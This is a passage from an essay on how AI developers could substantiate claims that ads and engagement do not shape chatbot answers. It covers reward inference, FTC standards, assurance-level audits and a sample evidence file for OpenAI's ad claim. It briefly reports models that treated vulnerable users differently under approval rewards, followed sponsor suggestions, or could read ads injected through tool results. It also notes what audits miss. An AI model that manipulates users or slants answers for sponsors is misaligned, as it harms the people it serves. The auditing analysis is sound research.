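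The researchers estimated this reward from samples of the two models' answers. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group whose other answers came from the baseline. In tests on Llama 2 7B with five known rewards, the reconstructed reward ranked pairs of answers the same way as the true one 85.8% of the time on average. The researchers acknowledged that several rewards could explain the same model and did not aim to recover the exact one.

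Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 examples of bad behaviour to find the features that reward it. This seriously limits an open-ended search, but it is less of a problem in a dispute over a specific claim, because the auditor already knows what to suspect and could write examples of, say, a chatbot trying to get users to come back.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) present a method for describing in plain English what a reward favours. The method needs the reward scores and copies of the model saved throughout training, so only a developer or someone with its cooperation can use it. They tried it on an openly available reward model meant to promote helpfulness. One run gave a weight of 0.35 to clear and specific practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to greater "permissiveness in discussing illegal or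 unethical acts". The method found an undesirable objective in 20 of 34 runs.

This appears to be the same reward model that Bou and colleagues used as their standard of helpfulness. An auditor could therefore recover a "helpfulness" reward perfectly and still not know whether it favours what helps people. A judge may not be able to tell from the plain-English descriptions either. Chen and colleagues showed people examples of a model's changing answers and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

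All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Buchanan and Foster (2026) applied a related method from economics to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked each model to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, then estimated how much weight it gave to return and to risk. They addressed non-identifiability in advance by selecting pairs of investments whose returns and risks varied as independently as possible. An auditor could choose prompts for a chatbot in the same way.

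The models never preferred an investment that was worse on both counts, and their rankings were mostly consistent. But irrelevant details affected their choices. When both options were identical, Sonnet 4.6 almost always chose the one in the same position. Adding a third, clearly worse investment changed the odds between the other two in every model, which contradicts the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three or more options. Two weights explained GPT-4o's choices much better than Sonnet's.

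Position effects are easy to cancel by presenting every pair in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did. But they measured the models' preferences, and a bigger limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows whether anyone rewarded the models for caution about investments. Their study is evidence that an auditor can estimate a commercial model's preference weights from its choices alone, but it doesn't show that those weights reveal how the company trained it.

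### Meeting the FTC's standard

The FTC's orders require methods that the relevant profession accepts, and inverse reinforcement learning has had little time to gain that acceptance for use on language models. *LocusRL* (2026) lists *The Alignment Auditor* and *IR³* among methods for auditing objectives, which shows that other researchers know of them but not that they rely on them.

The method also depends on choices that an opposing expert could attack, such as which earlier version of the model to use as the baseline. Developers train an assistant in several stages, and comparing the model before and after the last stage can detect only the aims introduced in that stage. Comparing the finished assistant with the pretrained model covers all the stages after pretraining but mixes their aims together. Outsiders usually have neither baseline for a commercial chatbot.

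The choice of features is just as important. Bou and colleagues used the model's unnamed internal numbers, so their weights can't be used directly to tell whether the model was optimized for return visits. An auditor who wants a named feature has to measure it. Return visits aren't visible in the text of an answer, so she would need the developer's usage data to predict them. If she left them out, their influence could look like a preference for something related, such as length or warmth.

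The auditor must also assume that one stable reward explains the behaviour. Developers commonly combine several rewards. Williams and colleagues trained an assistant on user approval, and it treated vulnerable users differently from everyone else. A single set of weights would average over such differences. Estimating the weights separately for different topics and kinds of user would help, but it would require more data.

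Even an accurate weight can be misread. If a developer rewards only thumbs-up ratings, and users who like an answer tend to return, the auditor may find a positive weight on return visits even though nobody rewarded them. The literal claim "we do not reward return visits" would still be true, and the developer's reward code would be better evidence for it. The inferred weight is more relevant to an implied claim that the chatbot doesn't behave as if return visits were rewarded.

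To count as competent and reliable evidence, the method would first have to work in blind trials on models that resemble the product, some trained with a reward for return visits and some without. The auditors' 95% ranges should contain the right answer about 95% of the time. Separate teams using different reasonable features should reach the same conclusion. The test prompts should include realistic conflicts between the user's interests and the company's.

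A developer could run part of this check on its own product. It knows what it rewarded, so it can test whether the method recovers those reward weights before trusting the method's other estimates.

Trials would have to include at least 59 models trained without the suspect reward, and produce no false accusations, to show with 95% confidence that auditors wrongly accuse an honest developer less than 5% of the time. Training 59 large models from scratch would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers could instead start from one pretrained model and repeat only the final stages of training, but the error rate they measured would apply only to aims introduced in those stages.

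## Independent audits and a sample evidence file

Developers hold the reward code, release records and baseline models that an outsider would need to infer a reward, and they can choose which results to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organizations check developers' claims, using secure access to information the companies keep private. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the paper is frank about what auditors can't yet do.

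### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are grades of confidence in an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, auditors have access to more information, so they rely less on claims they can't check.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through its programming interface, and a little internal information about one system | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model | $300,000 to $600,000 |
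| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, part of the training data, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The models' internal computations, the training data, and any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
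| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, mainly that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues gave these cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026, they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and might manage AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

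An AAL-1 audit would be of little use for checking a claim about training, because the auditor has only the company's word for how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor can read samples of the logs, ask product staff how they make decisions, and check that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch a claim that nobody checked or a report that leaves out bad results, but it probably wouldn't catch a company that lies. A sample might never include emails like the ones in the LendEDU case, whereas an agency with subpoena power can ask for all of them.

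### What carries over to advertising claims

The proposal concerns claims about safety and security, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Two of its four risk categories come close to optimization claims. One includes harm from a system "pursuing the wrong goal", and the other includes addiction to chatbots and emotional dependence on them. An auditor investigating either might well ask whether the developer rewarded long conversations.

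The rules on access, independence and expiry apply here with little change, as does the warning about "abstraction errors", which auditors make when they examine one part of a company and draw conclusions about the whole. Suppose an auditor correctly finds no trace of advertising in the training of a chatbot's main model, but the company sends shopping questions to a different model. Ads may still affect the answers to those questions.

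An advertising audit can be narrower than a safety audit in other ways. Stolen model weights and secret internal models are serious safety concerns, but they have little bearing on a claim about the chatbot people use. The auditor would instead need to talk to the growth and advertising teams and have experience with consumer surveys and randomized experiments.

Brundage and colleagues also noted that outside assessors rarely verify specific safety claims, partly because companies haven't made claims specific enough to verify. "Ads do not influence the answers" is more specific than most, so it would be a good candidate for an early audit.

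### Audits since the proposal

The most relevant development came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning to assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. The arrangements cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These resemble the safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is unsurprising, since people from Apollo, METR and Transluce worked on it. An assessment of alignment could produce evidence about what ChatGPT favours, but OpenAI did not present the program as a check on its advertising claims.

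Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, reported that a selected group of advertisers can get independent brand safety reports, which show whether their ads appear next to unsuitable content. Users would instead need a check of whether the ads affect the content.

Brundage has launched an institute, AVERI, mainly to promote audits rather than carry them out, though *The Launch of AVERI* mentions plans for some pilots. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 22, 2026, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, but its definitions concern catastrophic risk, not advertising.

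### An evidence file for one claim

OpenAI's statement that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" contains at least six claims that someone could check separately. The file below is an illustration, not a finding about whether the statement is true or what evidence OpenAI already holds.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | Result that would defeat it | When the evidence expires |
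|---|---|---|---|
| No ad reaches the model while it writes | Logs of everything the model reads, and a trial with ads switched off for random users | An ad in the model's input, or a shift towards advertisers too large to be chance | Logs: when the ad system, tools or system prompt change. Trial: at the next model update |
| Advertising did not shape training | Reward code and the sources of ratings and data, checked in an AAL-2 audit | A reward or data filter that uses ad clicks, ad revenue or advertisers' names | At the next training run, even a short one |
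| Advertising does not decide which version people get | Release criteria, A/B results, and interviews with whoever approved the launch | A version that the company chose or blocked because of its ad revenue | At the next release |
| The company optimizes for helpfulness | A written definition, and a study showing that the score tracks what helped people | No definition, or a score that rises as answers become more flattering and less accurate | Study: after about a year, or when the score or raters change. Model's results: at the next update |
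| It does so for "you" | Results for different kinds of user and question | A group that gets worse answers where these suit the company | At the next model update |
| Buyers understand "answers" as the company does | A copy test of the page | A substantial share who include material that sponsors do influence | When the page or the product changes |

The first part has the best public support. According to EconoTimes, a language model in OpenAI's separate ad system reads the conversation and nominates ads, and an auction sets their placement and price. Information therefore has to flow from the conversation to the ad system, and an auditor would check that none flows back. In Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI executive says ads are "technically separate" from answers, but the file needs the logs that show this separation.

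The auditor should check the second answer in a conversation as well as the first, because the model could read the text of an earlier ad if it stayed in the conversation's history. The Mount Sinai study of drug ads found that an ad in a model's input can change its recommendations. Ads could also arrive through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed 101,363 connection points for such tools and measured the ads that some tools place in the results they return to a model. The paper doesn't show that ChatGPT has read any of these ads, but the auditor would need logs that include tool results to rule it out.

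Advertising could influence training without anyone intending it. Suppose answers that mention products tend to trigger relevant ads, and some users click thumbs-up because they like the offer. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour answers that mention products, even though the developer gave it no advertising data. An auditor who only searched the reward code for the word "ad" would miss this. The developer could test for it by training one reward model on ratings from conversations with ads and another on ratings from similar conversations without them, then comparing their scores.

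Lawyers and engineers are most likely to disagree about release decisions. If a new version gave better answers but reduced ad clicks, and the company held it back because of the lost clicks, every answer would still be free of advertising. But many users would say that ads had influenced the answers they got. The copy test should include a question about this situation.

The audit should also test what people count as an answer, because the product keeps changing. A separate model now writes a neutral introduction for each ad. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, describes a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people chat with a business's agent after they click an ad. The business presumably influences what its agent says. If many users think they are still talking to ChatGPT, the claim should state more clearly which responses it covers.

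Some material a company might want to include, such as measures of user trust, doesn't belong in the file. In March, OpenAI reported that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Those metrics show how people feel, and users won't lose trust over an influence on their answers that they can't see.

### Keeping the file current

Logs showing that the ad system is separate can remain valid evidence after the model changes, but test results from the old model can't simply be applied to the new one. A full audit would often finish too late to cover the current model. If an AAL-2 audit takes three months and the company updates its model every six weeks, the company will have released two newer versions by the time the report is published.

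Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check more often the things that change faster. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release as it happens, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically. The auditors' conclusions would lapse when an assumption behind them stopped being true.

For the claim about ads, this could mean an annual audit of how the company handles advertising data, a check of the training and release records for each new version, and a fixed set of paired tests that the company reruns before launch. If the company doesn't test a new version until a month after release, it has no current evidence for its claim during that month.

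A claim can also go out of date without any change to the model. In February, OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation during its test, it would first show the most relevant ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, now describes an auction that takes account of relevance and bids and "aims to maximize both advertiser and user value". This is an ordinary way to sell ads, and it concerns which ad appears, not what the answer says. But the February description no longer matches how OpenAI chooses ads.

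### How much evidence is reasonable

Nobody could assemble perfect evidence for all six parts, and the law doesn't ask for it. The Pfizer factors decide how much is enough.

The type of claim is a reason to hold the part about ads to a demanding standard, because that part is a flat denial that users can't check by reading the answers they receive. The part about helpfulness is less definite, and a court might treat some of it as puffery.

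The type of product and the consequences of a false claim also favour a demanding standard, mostly because of scale. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week and its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. People use it to make purchases and other decisions. Suppose ads changed one purchase a year for 1% of a billion users, and each of those purchases cost $5 more than it should have. The loss would be $50 million a year, and no single user would notice it. (The rate and the $5 are invented.)

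However, a standard that no company could meet would stop honest companies from making true claims. If ChatGPT's answers really are independent of its ads, for example, people who can't afford a subscription get impartial advice for free, and it is useful for them to know that.

Cost is not a strong objection here. At the rate OpenAI reported in August, a $1 million audit would equal about nine hours of the company's ad revenue. The logs and reward code already exist, and switching ads off for a small random group would cost the company only the ad revenue from those users.

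The last factor, what experts consider reasonable, sets a different standard for each half of the claim. Engineers know how to trace where data goes, and randomized trials are standard in many fields, but experts have no accepted way to show that a model has learned to favour what helps people. OpenAI could therefore meet a high standard for the claim about ads with existing methods. For the claim about helpfulness, it could reasonably have a written definition, a study of whether its score tracks real benefits, and tests in which the user's interests conflict with the company's. If it couldn't produce these, it should make a narrower claim.

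The FTC might not require an outside auditor, since it let Workado do its own testing, but the case for one is stronger when the claim concerns training. An audit at AAL-2 seems about right. Requiring AAL-3 would mean waiting for methods that may not be ready, and the FTC has other ways to investigate the level of deception that AAL-3 is meant to guard against.

### A small company that resells a model

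A hypothetical company with five employees and $400,000 in annual revenue sells a hotel-booking assistant that runs on a large developer's model. It advertises the assistant as "optimized to find the best hotel for you". Even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost three-quarters of the company's annual revenue. The audit also wouldn't show how the developer trained the model, because the company doesn't have those records.

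A company that didn't train its model is still responsible for what it claims about the model. The FTC held Workado responsible for its claims about its model's accuracy, even though Workado hadn't trained the model. The documentation that EU law entitles such a company to wouldn't give it a good basis for a claim about training, so it shouldn't make one.

It does control the system prompt, the assistant's tools, its own contracts with hotels, and the choice of model version. So it could advertise, "No hotel pays us, and we don't tell the assistant to favour any hotel." Its contracts, accounts and dated copies of the prompt would support both statements. The prompt matters because the models Maier and colleagues tested often followed a mere suggestion to favour a sponsor.

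Some buyers would also take the advertisement to mean that the recommendations aren't slanted, so the company should test for slant. If it earns commission from some hotels, it could run 300 requests twice, once with the commission arrangement and once without. At five cents a run, the test would cost $30, plus the time to write realistic questions and read the answers. The company could use a fixed version of the model and repeat the test before switching to a new one.

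Brundage and colleagues excluded companies that only deploy other firms' models from their proposal, but they argued that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. One audit of a developer could serve everyone who builds on its model. If 5,000 companies relied on a $1 million audit, the cost would be $200 per company. Developers could include the result in their documentation, and the hotel company could cite it for the facts about training that it can't check.

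### Trade secrets and paid auditors

A developer may object that its reward code is among its most valuable secrets. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test secure chips that protect both the auditor's tests and the developer's model. So far this has worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

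An auditor checking an advertising claim also needs to tell the public very little, and could report that no reward used advertising data without revealing what the rewards were. A harder problem is that an auditor who works for several competing developers may carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This fits well with substantiation, because a seller that can't show its evidence is in much the same position as one that has none.

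The objection about payment is more serious. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors depend on a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, since the auditor will still want to be hired again.

Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all of an AI auditor's clients paid the same, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay. Donations don't fully solve the problem either, since they can also come from people in the industry. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former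 OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible funding sources, including insurers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund, but they don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. A levy seems the most suitable for advertising claims. Insurers care about losses they might have to cover, and a slightly slanted hotel recommendation is unlikely to cause one. With a levy, a regulator could assign the auditors, so developers couldn't choose lenient ones. Until a system like this exists, published audits should at least state who paid, who chose the auditor and what the auditor asked to see but didn't get.

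### Would developers make vaguer claims?

A substantiation rule could leave users knowing less than before, because a developer could avoid all of this work by replacing "We do not optimize for time spent" with "Made for you". The new slogan would probably count legally as puffery, and users would lose a specific promise that someone could have checked.

If the developer had no evidence for the old promise, though, users lose little when it disappears. They lose more when a developer drops a true and useful claim because proving it costs too much. That is most likely at small companies, and it is the best reason to let the required evidence vary with the size of the risk and to accept cheap evidence for narrow claims. OpenAI could pay for an audit with a few hours' ad revenue, so dropping a claim to avoid one would mean giving up a selling point to save a trivial sum.

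Vague wording also protects a developer less than it seems to. "Made for you" next to a paragraph about ads may still imply that ads don't affect the answers, and a copy test could show that customers read it that way. A word like "unbiased" is worse for the developer than a precise claim because, under Ferguson's reasoning in IntelliVision, the developer would need evidence for every reasonable meaning of the word. Only slogans with almost no factual content fall outside the rule, and they do little to reassure a customer who is worried about ads.

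Competition might lead developers to make some specific claims again. At present, a careless company can make the same promise as a careful one at lower cost, so buyers have little reason to believe either. If only companies with evidence could say "no advertising data in training", the phrase would be more valuable to them. This depends on buyers noticing the difference, and most people choosing a free chatbot probably won't. Hospitals, schools and government agencies are better placed, because they can require evidence in a contract and refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't provide it.
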